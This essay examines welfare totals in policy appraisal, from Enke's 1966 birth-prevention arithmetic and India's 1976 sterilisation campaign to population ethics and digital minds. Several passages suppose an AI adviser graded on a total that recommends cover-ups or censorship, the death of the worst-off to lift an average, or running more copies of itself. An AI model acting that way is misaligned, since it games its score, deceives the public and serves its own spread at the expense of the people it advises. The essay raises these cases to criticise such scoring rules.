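In the 1960s, economists began to calculate what preventing a birth was worth to a poor country. One of them was Stephen Enke of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *The Economic Aspects of Slowing Population Growth*, Enke (1966) compared two ways of raising income per head in a country of 5 million people that produces $500 million a year.

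1. The government invests $5 million in factories over ten years. At a return of 15%, this adds $0.75 million to yearly output, a rise of 0.15%.
2. The government spends the same $5 million on contraception, at $1 per participant per year. That pays for 500,000 participants at a time. If each would otherwise have 0.15 births a year, the programme prevents 750,000 births over the decade, or 15% of the original population.
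3. Since 15% is a hundred times 0.15%, Enke concluded that money spent on reducing births could be "100 or so times more effective" in raising income per head.

Under other assumptions about fertility and investment returns, the ratio ranged from 50 to 250. The result depends on dividing output by population. A welfare measure that counts additional people as a gain, like the one in *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2024), would push the result in the opposite direction.

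Enke also estimated that, in a country with an income of $100 per head, permanently preventing a birth was worth about $260, because the child would consume for 15 years before producing anything. He valued a vasectomy at $275 if the man's wife was 25 and $148 if she was 35. He suggested paying volunteers bonuses of roughly these amounts, which were more than a year's average income.

He assumed throughout that people would volunteer, and wrote that a government in a free society could slow population growth only as far as adults wanted fewer children. But his calculation includes neither consent nor the parents' wish for another child. An operation on an unwilling man prevents the same number of births as one on a volunteer, so the calculation gives it the same value.

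His analysis shows where the pressure to use force would come from. In an example with 10 million potential participants, a small budget runs out before the supply of willing people does, but above $2.5 million the willing people run out first. A government that still wants to prevent more births can then switch to more effective methods, but eventually it has to recruit more people by persuading, paying or forcing them.

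Enke's figures reached the White House before this article appeared. In April 1965, the adviser Robert Komer reported the hundredfold ratio to President Lyndon Johnson in *Memorandum From Robert Komer of the National Security Council Staff*. Komer cautioned that the figures came from a single economist and said he was not pushing for a big American campaign, but he suggested gradually using foreign aid as an incentive for poor countries to make more effort on birth control. Johnson later made a similar argument in public. The Wilson Quarterly (1986) quotes him saying in 1967 that $5 of family planning aid would do more for many poor countries than $100 of development aid.

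Historians' accounts differ on how much the calculation influenced US policy. According to Connelly's *Controlling Passions*, one of Enke's studies convinced Johnson to withhold food aid from India despite the threat of famine, and India then agreed to pay people who accepted sterilisation or an intrauterine device. The US State Department's Office of the Historian describes a more cautious policy. By late 1965, White House staff had decided to respond only to requests for help and not to advocate particular national policies. The Office's *Editorial Note* records that in 1967 a Senate committee backed $50 million a year for family planning abroad, in an amendment that specified "voluntary" programmes.

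These accounts are compatible, because a written principle does not show how Johnson used food shipments in private. But he had other reasons to pressure India, including its farm policy and its criticism of the Vietnam War. Enke's numbers probably helped bring in American money and Indian incentive payments, but they were not the only cause.

### India's sterilisation campaign

India had started a family planning programme in 1952, long before Enke's papers. The Ford Foundation's representative in India designed and financed parts of it, according to The Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India*. Officials were using pressure by the early 1970s. In 1971, one camp in Kerala carried out about 60,000 sterilisations in a month. Connelly writes that many who came were desperately poor, and that their numbers rose when incentive payments went up or famine threatened.

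In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, her government then suspended civil liberties, cancelled elections, censored the press and arrested tens of thousands of people. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, made sterilisation one of his causes. A national population policy followed in April 1976.

Over the next twelve months, doctors sterilised about 8.3 million people, more than three times as many as in the year before. Most were men. The post *India, 1977* quotes Connelly's book on the methods. Officials made sterilisation a condition for irrigation water, ration cards, rickshaw licences, medical care and promotion at work. They also demolished slums and told residents they could build new homes elsewhere only if they agreed to the operation. In several places the police and army fired on crowds to keep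 the sterilisation camps open. By the official count, 1,774 people died from botched operations.

Foreign donors knew about the coercion. Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, flew to Delhi to offer support and wrote that India was "at long last" dealing with its population problem. The World Bank, Sweden and the International Planned Parenthood Federation decided to increase their funding.

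Economic advice helped supply the aim. In *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, Williams draws on the papers of the official inquiry into the Emergency to argue that the government saw family planning as a technical fix for poverty. It could do so because the idea that development required population control was already well established, and Enke was one of many who had contributed to it.

Politics explains the use of force much better. Indian History Collective's *The Emergency Package*, drawing on the historian Gyan Prakash, describes coercion that began before the Emergency and that Sanjay Gandhi then drove "into high gear". Sur (2021), in *Why is the Vaccination Rate Low in India?*, cites an earlier finding that a state capital's distance from Delhi accounted for two-thirds of the differences between states in excess sterilisations. Distance had explained none of the differences the year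 before. If officials had been calculating where a prevented birth was worth most, closeness to Sanjay Gandhi probably would not have mattered so much. Connelly does not trace the orders of 1976 to Enke's papers, and Enke never recommended compulsion.

The calculation can still be criticised for what it left out. An official who looked only at Enke's figures would have seen 8.3 million successes. That number was misleading even as a guide to births prevented. An earlier study in Uttar Pradesh found that staff had falsified the ages of men having vasectomies and that almost half were over 50, so many of the operations probably prevented few births. Connelly also cites research suggesting that family planning programmes account for at most about a quarter of the worldwide fall in fertility since the 1950s. Economists have continued to produce very high estimates of the benefits. Lam (2012),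 in *Perspective Paper on “Population Growth” for Copenhagen Consensus 2012*, was sceptical of a later set that put the benefits at 90 or more times the costs.

### Do violations lower the total anyway?

Utilitarians can reply that the Indian campaign was a disaster by their own standard. When a government violates people's rights, others become afraid, stop trusting officials and expect worse to come. Anyone who includes these effects will usually find that the violation lowers total welfare.

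Sur's main results support this. The health ministry that ran the sterilisation campaign launched India's childhood vaccination programme a year after the campaign ended. Using survey data from 2015–16, Sur estimates that an average excess of sterilisations lowered a state's full vaccination rate by 8.1 percentage points. The rate across the whole sample was only 32.1%. Mothers in heavily affected states were also more likely to give birth at home, and the reasons they gave included distrust of health facilities.

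Sur also estimates that the average excess raised the share of young children who had died by 2.7 percentage points, against an overall figure of 4.5%. An effect that large calls for caution. Sur uses distance from Delhi to separate the campaign from other causes, but states near Delhi may differ from distant ones in other ways that affect child health. This is less likely because distance did not predict sterilisations in the year before the campaign, or extra sterilisations of women during it. The exact numbers are uncertain, but the evidence that the campaign did lasting damage to public health is fairly strong.

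More generally, governments seem to gain little by denying people rights. In *Development as Freedom*, Sen (2000) finds little evidence from comparisons between countries that authoritarian politics helps economic growth. An adviser with good forecasts would therefore recommend against most violations. But this defence fails in several kinds of cases.

A total can miss later harm if it covers only a short period. Enke's main estimates covered 15 years because, he wrote, few heads of government look further ahead. Sur measured the damage to vaccination almost 40 years after the campaign. Even if an analyst included those later years, at a discount rate of 15% a year, a rate Enke used, a death 40 years away would count as less than 1/250 of a death today. If developers grade an AI adviser on forecasts for the next five years, the lost trust will barely affect its score.

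The defence also fails if the violation stays secret. The surgeon's other patients will stay away from hospital only if they find out what happened to the visitor. Notes on Nozick from Pomona College describe a sheriff who can execute one innocent man to prevent a riot that would kill ten people. A utilitarian can answer that the execution might have other bad consequences, but most of the obvious ones depend on somebody discovering that the man was innocent. If fear is the main harm a violation does, hiding the violation raises the score. An adviser graded on the total could then have a reason to recommend a cover-up as well as the violation, and censorship would count as a benefit whenever it kept people calm.

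Violations against a small minority are even harder to rule out this way, because the majority may feel safe. Suppose the ten evicted residents belong to an ethnic group with 30 other members in the region, each at 9 after the project. Even if fear drove all 30 down to 0, the total would fall by only 270. Option C would still score 570 and beat option A, so fear within a group that small can't change the recommendation.

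Elections leave small groups exposed in the same way, because ten evicted residents are too few to vote a government out. By contrast, India's sterilisation campaign had affected millions of men and their families. When Indira Gandhi called an election in 1977, her party lost 141 of the 142 seats in the states where sterilisations had risen most.

### Following rules

Rule utilitarians offer a different defence. They use the total to judge general rules rather than single decisions, and say officials should follow the best rules even when breaking one seems likely to do more good.

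Suppose officials forecast a gain of 100 WELLBYs from each of 20 eviction schemes. Fifteen forecasts are right, but the other five schemes lose 500 WELLBYs each. If officials approve every scheme with a positive forecast, they gain 1,500 and lose 2,500, so a flat ban on forced evictions would have been better by 1,000. Officials often overestimate the benefits of their projects, especially when they want to build them, so this argument for a ban has some force.

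This argument for the ban depends on officials making mistakes. If a better forecaster could identify four of the five bad schemes in advance, approving the remaining 16 would gain 1,500 WELLBYs and lose 500. The ban would then forgo a net 1,000 WELLBYs, so maximising the total would mean replacing it with a rule that allows evictions on the forecaster's advice. The argument for protecting residents from an AI adviser's recommendations therefore weakens as the adviser becomes more accurate, even though the residents were never objecting to miscalculation.

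The philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised a related objection in 1956. If the only point of a rule is to increase welfare, and an official knows that breaking it this time will increase welfare, he has no good reason to obey. Smart called obedience in such a case "rule worship". A rule utilitarian can answer that officials rarely have such knowledge but often think they do. That is a good reason to train people to keep promises and respect property without recalculating each time. But that reason doesn't apply to option C as described, where everyone knows the effects with certainty.

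The best rule might also single out a minority. A rule that allowed officials to evict anyone would worry the whole region, while one that allowed them to evict only members of a group of 40 would worry very few people. If the gains were the same, rule utilitarians would have to prefer the discriminatory rule, unless they counted discrimination as bad in itself, which would mean giving up welfarism.

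### Measuring the distress

Another reply is that a good survey will measure the harm. Being forced out of one's home is humiliating and frightening, and if the ten residents feel that way, they will report lower life satisfaction. Analysts who think the score misses something can ask more questions.

This is a fair answer to the objection that totals must ignore the misery of losing a home, since Option C's score already includes a loss of 5 points for each resident. But better measurement cannot help when a person does not feel the violation or cannot report it. The visitor whom the surgeon kills cannot answer a questionnaire, though an analyst can still count his lost years. A woman whose doctor sterilises her during another operation without telling her may report no change.

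Measuring feelings also means counting everyone else's. Following Rawls, Sen objects that welfarists must count the pleasure people take in seeing others with less liberty. If the 890 neighbours disliked the ten residents and each gained an extra 0.1 points from seeing them go, the total would rise by 89, more than the residents lose. Harsanyi wanted to exclude pleasures that come from sadism, envy or resentment. Most people would agree, but Sen points out that even disregarding such pleasures means rejecting welfarism, because the source of a feeling then matters as well as its strength.

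Finally, if the total includes distress, an adviser has a reason to choose victims who will feel the least distress. If officials could find ten residents who would each drop by 3 points instead of 5, option C's score would rise from 840 to 860. These might be people with modest expectations, or people so used to bad treatment that another eviction would hardly surprise them.

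## What happens to a total when a policy changes how many people exist?

An adviser can raise a welfare total by recommending a policy that adds people, even if no existing person becomes better off. Option D adds 140 people at 5 and leaves the original 1,000 unchanged. It scores 700 WELLBYs, compared with 450 for option A.

Like option D, nearly all large policy decisions change how many people will exist, and even which people, as Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears (2022) point out. Broome (2005) gives the example of safer roads, which save some people from an early death. Many of those people go on to have children who would otherwise never have existed.

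Suppose a road scheme saves a woman of 20, who lives another 60 years with a life satisfaction of 7.5 out of 10, which adds 450 WELLBYs. If she has two children who each live for 80 years at 7.5, they add 1,200, and the grandchildren add more. If an appraisal included all of them, most of the value of saving her would come from her descendants, and saving a man of 20 who never has children would count for far less. Officials normally leave the descendants out, which keeps the sums manageable but is also a decision about whether new lives count.

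### Scoring option D

*Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) sets out the main rules economists and philosophers have for comparing populations of different sizes.

- Total: add up how far each person's life is above or below the neutral point, where a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it.
- Average: divide the total by the number of people.
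- Critical level: add up how far each person is above or below a fixed level, which is usually higher than the neutral point. Adding someone improves the outcome only if her life is above that level.

| Rule | Calculation for option D | Result | Compared with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, neutral point 0 | 140 × (5 − 0) | +700 | Above A and B |
| Total, neutral point 2 | 140 × (5 − 2) | +420 | Below A, above B |
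| Critical level 5 | 140 × (5 − 5) | 0 | Level with doing nothing |
| Average | 8,200 ÷ 1,140 | 7.50 falls to 7.19 | Below doing nothing |

The same 1,000 people exist before and after options A, B and C, so anything subtracted from each person's level cancels out and the options keep their scores. Officials can therefore appraise most policies without choosing a neutral point, but they have to choose one when a policy adds people or prevents deaths.

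### Surveys of the neutral point

The choice makes a large difference to life-saving programmes. In Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, someone whom a programme saves would live another 30 years at 7. If the neutral point is 5, saving that person is worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 WELLBYs. If it is 2, the figure is 150. (A full calculation would also discount later years and add the grief that the family avoids.)

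Researchers have tried to settle this by asking people. Dupret and Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, a charity evaluator, collected eight estimates, most from small surveys. The last column shows how each estimate would affect option D.

| What researchers asked about | Respondents | Neutral point | Option D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The point on the ladder that is worse than dying | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 | +622 |
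| When life is no longer worth living | 79, UK | 1.26 | +524 |
| Trading length of life against quality | 75, UK | 2.00 | +420 |
| Policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 | +365 |
| When they would prefer being alive to being dead | 35, probably UK | 2.49 | +351 |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 | +344 |
| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 128, UK | 5.30 | −42 |
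| The minimum acceptable for living an extra year | 101, probably UK | 6.05 | −147 |

Option D beats A only if the neutral point is below about 1.8, and it beats B only if the neutral point is below about 2.1. The UK Treasury's guidance cites the estimate of 2.00, from an unpublished study of 75 people, and at that level D beats B but loses to A. At 2.82, the average of all eight estimates, D loses to both, but that average is hard to interpret because it combines answers to eight different questions. The figures of 1.26 and 5.30 come from the same pilot, the Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, and differ because one question was about whether life is worth living and the other was about satisfaction with life.

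Larger samples would make each answer more precise, but researchers would still have to decide which question to ask. Dupret and Plant argue that the right question depends on what welfare is. If welfare is happiness, a neutral life has as much unhappiness as happiness, which suggests that the neutral point is the middle of a happiness scale. If welfare is a person's own judgement of her life, she may be entitled to decide where the neutral point lies, and it could differ between people.

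Both ends of the range cause problems. With a neutral point of 0, no life can count as bad, even one of constant agony, because nobody can report a level below 0. With a neutral point of 5, keeping someone alive at 3 counts as a loss of two WELLBYs a year. An adviser graded this way would score higher if the region's 100 residents at 3 died than if they lived on unchanged, although most people in their position would presumably want to live.

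The scale itself may be part of the problem. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people answer relative to what seems attainable where they live, so their answers are a poor guide to how good their lives are in absolute terms. In a passage Kiely quotes in an online discussion, MacAskill mentions somebody who answered 10 out of 10 despite an aortic aneurysm and seventeen years in a horrible marriage. Plant replied there that people sensibly take "the best" to mean the best that is realistically possible. That is a fair defence of using the scale to compare people, but it doesn't locate the neutral point. If that point is between 1 and 2, as a British survey suggests, MacAskill estimates that between 5% and 10% of the world's people have lives below it.

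The neutral point can also affect policies that don't add people, because officials use it to convert QALYs into WELLBYs. Suppose people in full health report 8 on average. With a neutral point of 2, a year of full health is worth six WELLBYs, so the Treasury's £70,000 per QALY works out at about £11,700 per WELLBY. With a neutral point of 5.3, it works out at about £25,900, and that difference could decide whether a mental health scheme is judged worth its cost.

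### The repugnant conclusion

Even if everyone agreed on the neutral point, a total would let more people make up for lower welfare per person without limit. If the neutral point is 0, a population of 1,000 people at 7.5 has a total of 7,500, so the rule ranks it below a population of 7,501 people at 1. The same problem arises if the neutral point is 2. The 1,000 people then have a total of 5,500, and just over 55,000 people at 2.1 would have a larger one.

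Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Its general form, which Arrhenius gives in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, is that for any population of people with very high welfare, there is a better one in which everyone has very low positive welfare, other things being equal.

Equity weights make this worse. If officials add up the square roots of people's welfare levels instead of the levels themselves, the 1,000 people at 7.5 score about 2,739 and each person at 1 scores 1. Matching the 1,000 then takes about 2,739 people at 1 instead of 7,500, because the square root discounts the smaller population's higher welfare. The weights protect people at the bottom of a fixed population, as intended, but here they favour creating more people near the bottom.

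### What is wrong with averages

Averages avoid these results, since 7.5 is higher than 1 however many people there are. Many people will also like how they score option D. But Adhami and colleagues point out that an average can rise because people with below-average lives disappear. If the 100 residents at 3 died painlessly and nobody mourned them, the region's average would rise from 7.50 to 8.00. Option B, which lifts the same 100 people to 7, raises it only to 7.90. An adviser graded on average life satisfaction would therefore score better by letting the worst-off residents die than by helping them.

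Defenders can avoid this result by averaging over whole lives and including everyone who has ever lived. The 100 would then stay in the average after they died, and their shortened lives would lower it. But this makes the value of a new life depend on people whom the policy doesn't affect. Suppose the region belongs to a country where another 9,000 people are at 4. The national average is 4.35, and adding the 140 people at 5 raises it slightly. Option D then counts as an improvement when scored for the country but a setback when scored for the region, even though its effects are the same. If the average covered all of history, officials would need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt to judge whether option D was good.

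Using average welfare also gives odd results when lives are bad. With a neutral point of 2, a life at 1 is bad for the person who lives it. Adding ten such people to the 1,000 lowers the average to 7.44, whereas adding the 140 people at 5 lowers it to 7.19, so the rule ranks adding ten bad lives above adding 140 good ones. In a population where everyone is at 0.5, adding people at 1 counts as an improvement because their lives are slightly less bad than everyone else's.

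### What is wrong with critical levels

Many people think that creating a person is neither good nor bad in itself. Broome (1996), in *The welfare economics of population*, examined whether average, critical-level and other rules could accommodate this intuition, which is hard to state consistently. Suppose adding 140 people at welfare level 5 is exactly as good as adding nobody, and so is adding the same 140 people at level 6. The two additions must then be equally good, yet the second is better for all 140 people. So adding people can be exactly neutral at no more than one level of welfare. If that critical level is 5, adding people is good above 5 and bad below it.

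Someone could instead count only the welfare of the original 1,000 people. Option D would then score 0 whatever the 140 new lives were like, even if they were lives of constant pain, which almost everyone thinks there is reason not to create.

Blackorby and colleagues favour a critical level above the neutral point because it avoids the repugnant conclusion. If the level is 5, people at 1 don't raise the score, so no number of them can outweigh 1,000 people at 7.5. The ranking of two policies also never depends on people whom neither policy affects, as it can with averages, so an evaluator doesn't need to know how well off the ancient Egyptians were.

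The cost falls on lives between the neutral point and the critical level. With a neutral point of 2, someone at 4 has a life that is good for her, but adding her lowers the score by 1. Compare two policies:

| Policy | Are the new lives good for those who live them? | Score with a critical level of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Add ten people at 1 | No | 10 × (1 − 5) = −40 |
| Add a hundred people at 4 | Yes | 100 × (4 − 5) = −100 |

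The rule ranks the ten bad lives above the hundred good ones, a result philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. Lowering the critical level doesn't remove this result, but it takes more good lives to produce it. At a critical level of 2.5, ten people at 1 score −15 and 151 people at 2.4 score −15.1, so the ten still rank higher.

A developer who puts a critical level into a scoring rule also has to restrict it to the creation of new people. Blackorby and colleagues apply their critical level to a whole life. If the rule instead subtracted 5 from every year of anyone's life, a medicine that kept an existing resident alive at 3 would lower the total by two points a year, just as it would with a neutral point of 5.

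### Can any rule avoid all of this?

Philosophers have looked for a better rule since the 1980s and have produced a series of proofs that none exists. A short argument, with the neutral point again set at 0, shows why.

1. Start with 1,000 people at 7.5.
2. Add 9,000 people at 0.2. Their lives are just worth living and nobody else is affected, so this does not make things worse. The total is now 9,300.
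3. Move all 10,000 people to 1. The total rises to 10,000 and everybody is now equal, so this is an improvement.
4. Therefore 10,000 people at 1 are better than 1,000 people at 7.5.

Avoiding the conclusion requires rejecting a step. Anyone who uses average welfare or a critical level rejects step 2, and must then explain what is bad about adding lives that are good for the people living them and harm nobody. Rejecting step 3 means preferring an unequal distribution to an equal one with a larger total. The remaining option is to deny that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next, but then no single score can represent the ranking.

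One might hope to escape by giving up step 2 and finding a rule that at least avoids the worst results. In 2000 the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, whom Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, credit with leading this work, proved that this fails too. His theorem uses weaker conditions:

- If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the first is better.
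- If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing population, it is at least as bad to add more people who are even worse off.
- Adding enough people with excellent lives, plus one person whose life is slightly bad, is at least as good as adding the same number of people whose lives are all barely worth living.

Any ranking based on welfare that meets these conditions must do at least one of three things: imply the repugnant conclusion, imply the sadistic conclusion, or rank some perfectly equal population below an unequal one of the same size with less total welfare. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, accept that such proofs are sound but deny that they should paralyse policymakers.

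### A truce over the repugnant conclusion

If every rule has some unwelcome consequence, the repugnant conclusion may be the one to accept. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers, economists and others agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that avoiding it should no longer be the central goal of research on population. Several of them have written about Harsanyi's theorem, including Greaves, Gustafsson, Fleurbaey and Ng.

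They disagree about why. Some distrust the intuition because people can't picture very large numbers and tend to imagine a life barely worth living as a bad one. Others think the idea of a life "worth living" is too unclear for the conclusion to mean much.

Some of the signatories also argue that averages don't avoid the problem. If a million people are at 0 and no policy can affect them, adding 1,000 people at 7.5 brings the average to about 0.0075, while adding 10,000 people at 1 brings it to about 0.0099. So the average can also favour many poor lives over a smaller number of excellent ones, if enough badly off people already exist.

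Several readers criticized the statement in the online discussion under a post by Spears (2021), one of the signatories. They objected that a long list of names is not an argument, and that nobody had surveyed the philosophers who disagree. Spears replied that the paper takes a substantive position, and that joint statements are normal in fields that advise governments. The critics are right that 29 signatures don't show what the field believes. But the statement makes a modest claim, and the impossibility theorems support it. If every rule has at least one consequence that seems unacceptable, having such a consequence isn't enough to rule out totals.

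The signatories say they neither endorse nor oppose ranking by totals, so a developer can't cite them as support for training an adviser on a total. The rival rules already disagree about option D, which adds 140 people to a region of 1,000, although some signatories suggest that the rules may agree about every choice governments really face. These signatories also say that the conclusion may never matter in practice, because no government can create an enormous population, and they may be right about that.

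### National income and economic growth

GDP involves the same choice between a total and an average. Suppose each of option D's 140 people produces £20,000 a year. The region's GDP rises by nearly 8%, from £36 million to £38.8 million, while GDP per head falls by over 5%, from £36,000 to about £34,000. A government could truthfully describe the same policy as strong growth or as a fall in living standards, even though no original resident becomes richer or poorer.

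The result also depends on where the new people come from. If the 140 had moved from a place where they were at 4, option D would be a gain of one point each for people who exist either way. The total would rise by 140 WELLBYs, and officials could calculate this without a neutral point or a critical level. GDP per head would still fall by the same amount, so it would not reflect the gain.

Economists usually measure growth per head. Adhami and colleagues asked how growth would look if added lives counted too. They multiply the number of people by the welfare each gets from consumption, which leads to a simple formula:

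welfare growth = *v* × population growth + growth in consumption per head

Here *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the United States in 2006, they start with the $7.4 million the Environmental Protection Agency uses as the value of preventing one death. Spread over the 40 years a middle-aged American could still expect to live, this comes to $185,000 a year. Consumption per person was $38,000, so *v* is 4.87, and a 1% rise in population counts as much as a 4.87% rise in everyone's consumption. In poorer countries *v* is lower, and the average across countries and years is 2.7.

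Across 101 countries from 1960 to 2019, consumption per person grew by an average of 2.1% a year, while total welfare grew by 6.2%. Population growth accounts for 66% of that welfare growth, or 51% when larger countries are given more weight.

| Country | Growth in consumption per head (% a year) | Contribution of population | Welfare growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1.8 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| United States | 2.2 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
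| China | 3.8 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| Japan | 3.2 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 0.8 | 3.7 |

Consumption per head, the usual measure, rose sixfold in Japan and threefold in Mexico, but total welfare grew far more in Mexico. In the 2010s, Japan's consumption per head was still rising by 0.4% a year, while its population was shrinking and its total welfare fell by 0.3% a year.

These figures assume that a year in a new person's life is worth as much as an extra year for someone already alive. The value of *v* comes from what people demand in return for accepting a slightly higher risk of dying. Someone who dies loses the life she has, along with her plans and the people she loves, and nobody has these things to lose before being conceived. Adhami and colleagues call their assumption a natural baseline, which is reasonable for someone who already accepts totals, but people who don't will see it as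 the point in dispute.

The neutral point also creates a technical problem in their work. Under one standard formula for how fast the benefit of consumption declines, *v* is negative in 1960 for 84 of the 101 countries. In those countries the average person's life would count as worse than no life, and every birth would lower welfare. They found this hard to reconcile with evidence on how people in poor countries value their lives, so they changed the formula to keep *v* from going below zero. Population-weighted welfare growth then falls from 5.9% to 4.5% a year. It is 4.4% if they instead halve the value of preventing a death, again with a safeguard against negative values. Consumption per head grew by 2.8% on the same weighting, so population still contributes more than a third of welfare growth in both cases.

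Some population growth comes from people living longer, and those who see no value in added births can still count the extra years. Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025), in *Supplemental Appendix for Population and Welfare*, estimate this share of growth for 24 mostly rich countries. The countries' populations grew by 0.72% a year and would have grown by 0.53% if death rates at each age had stayed at their starting levels. So about a quarter of the growth came from longer lives and the rest from births and migration. In Japan, longer lives account for most of the growth.

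Adhami and colleagues make no policy recommendations, partly because their measure doesn't account for how extra people affect pollution or the supply of new ideas. But Coefficient Giving's Abundance and Growth Fund already uses a similar, though not identical, approach to value policies that affect growth, according to the funder's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026). In climate research, most models maximise the total wellbeing of everyone in the world, although some researchers have proposed the average instead, as Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Economics* reports. An adviser graded on total welfare would have a reason to favour policies that raise birth rates. Enke's calculation, which valued a prevented birth by its effect on income per head, created the opposite incentive, and neither measure records whether the parents wanted the child.

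### Should a fertility clinic get credit for the child?

In health care, counting the welfare of people who would not otherwise exist can change the value of a treatment more than a hundredfold. Suppose a course of fertility treatment costs £20,000 for each baby born, and the parents gain 0.5 QALYs in all. If only their gain counts, the treatment costs £40,000 per QALY, which is outside NICE's normal range. If the child can expect 70 QALYs and those count too, the cost drops to about £280 per QALY, which few treatments for existing patients could match.

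Health economists usually count only the parents' gain. They reason that a QALY measures an improvement in a patient's health, and a child who has not been conceived is not a patient. Neonatal care is different because the newborn already exists and would die without it. They can therefore credit the 70 QALYs to a hospital that saves her, but not to the clinic that helped to conceive her.

Someone who ranks outcomes strictly by total QALYs has no basis for that distinction, since both services lead to the same 70 years of healthy life. She would also have to count contraception as a loss. If a £100 course of contraception prevented one birth, it would lower the total by 70 QALYs, and a family planning clinic would look like one of the most harmful services a government could fund. Most people would take this as a reason to leave the child's QALYs out of both calculations. But if they were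 left out entirely, a clinic could ignore the fact that a treatment made a child more likely to be born with a short and painful life.

An AI adviser trained on QALYs would adopt whichever convention its developers used to calculate the score. The developers might not notice they had chosen one, especially if most of the training examples involved a fixed group of patients.

### Minds that can be copied

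Human populations grow slowly, which limits how far any adviser can raise a total by adding people. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, 2021) considers populations without this limit, made up of computer programs whose interests and experiences matter morally. Nobody knows whether such programs exist or ever will. If they do, anyone with spare hardware could copy one in minutes, and the copies could multiply until the money to run them ran out. Some might also think much faster than humans, need fewer resources, or be capable of greater happiness.

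Suppose a digital mind with a life satisfaction of 5 costs £360 a year to run. A tenth of the region's £36 million GDP would pay for 10,000 of them. If the neutral point is 2, each would add 3 WELLBYs a year, for a total of 30,000, compared with 840 for option C, the best of the policies for humans. If halving someone's income lowers her life satisfaction by half a point, the residents would lose about 76 WELLBYs in total from giving up a tenth of their income. An AI adviser graded on total welfare would have no reason to stop at a tenth of GDP, and would be recommending that officials run more systems like itself.

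The other rules don't prevent this either. With a critical level of 5, the copies score 0, but if developers can build minds at 6 for the same price, 10,000 of them score 10,000. Using the average doesn't help, because if the 10,000 copies were all at 10 and every human resident fell to 0, average life satisfaction would be 9.1, higher than under any of the four original options. The argument that the repugnant conclusion is harmless in practice also becomes weaker, because it assumes that enormous populations are infeasible.

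A developer could give digital minds no weight in the score. That would be harmless if digital minds have no welfare, but if they do, the adviser could recommend running millions of programs that suffer to save a little money, and its score would not fall.

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources between humans and digital minds that benefit far more from each unit: giving everything to humans, giving everything to the digital minds, or, as a compromise, giving 99.99% to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans. Because an economy with advanced digital minds could be vastly richer than today's, they suggest that 0.01% might be at least 90% as good for humans as having everything. The compromise also achieves about 99.99% of the largest possible total. An adviser graded on that total would still score slightly higher by recommending that humans get nothing.

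## Does a good score make a decision legitimate?

Suppose an AI adviser with carefully chosen equity weights recommends option B, which lifts the region's 100 worst-off residents from 3 to 7, and B really is the best of the four policies. Officials adopt it the same evening, without a vote or a hearing. When residents ask why they have to pay for it, the officials reply that it had the highest score. Many residents would object to this way of governing even if they liked the policy.

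The decision lacks procedural legitimacy, the standing a decision gets from who made it, how they made it, and whether the people bound by it could see and contest the reasons. Legitimacy gives people a reason to go along with decisions they think are wrong. A voter whose party loses an election still pays the new government's taxes. Being correct doesn't give people that reason. If a judge convicts a defendant on the toss of a coin, nobody should accept the verdict, even if the defendant happens to be guilty.

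A decision can be legitimate without the consent of everyone it affects. If everyone had to consent, any one of the ten residents in option C could stop the project. A fair public procedure gives them a hearing, reasons for the decision and an appeal, but the government may then overrule them, as with compulsory purchase of land. Even a fair procedure doesn't make every result acceptable. If the region voted to evict the ten for a modest gain, they could still complain that the majority had violated their rights.

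Popularity isn't enough for legitimacy. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) treat legitimacy as the question of what entitles those who control an automated system to make its decisions, and they criticise theorists who confuse this with public acceptance. If a software company allocated the region's housing and a poll found that 90% of residents liked the results, the poll would not show that anyone had given the company the right to do it.

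### Four conditions for a fair process

In the 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin studied how American health insurers decided which treatments to cover. Reasonable people disagree about how much priority the sickest patients should get, or when many small benefits outweigh a large one, and no principle that everyone accepts settles the matter. Daniels and Sabin therefore asked what kind of process would give people on the losing side a good reason to accept the result. They proposed four conditions:

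- Publicity: decision-makers publish their decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance: fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant to meeting needs with limited resources.
- Appeal: people can challenge a decision, and decision-makers revise it if new evidence or arguments justify a change.
- Enforcement: a regulator, a court or some other body makes sure that decision-makers meet the other conditions.

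NICE endorsed this framework in its 2008 principles on social value judgements. Suppose an adviser graded on WELLBYs recommends option A over option B and supports the recommendation with only the two totals, 450 and 400.

The adviser does fairly well on publicity because anyone can redo the sums. Outsiders couldn't do that when Oregon's commissioners moved treatments up and down their list by hand. But a resident who scores 3 may ask why a half-point gain for somebody at 8 should count as much as a half-point gain for her. The two gains count equally in the total, but the calculation doesn't show why they should.

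The adviser gives only one relevant reason for a policy, that it increases welfare. Fair-minded people would agree that this counts in the policy's favour, but most would also want to know how badly off the recipients are and whether the council has made them any promises. Developers could add weights for how badly off people are, as NICE does for severe illness, but they would then have to publish and defend the weights.

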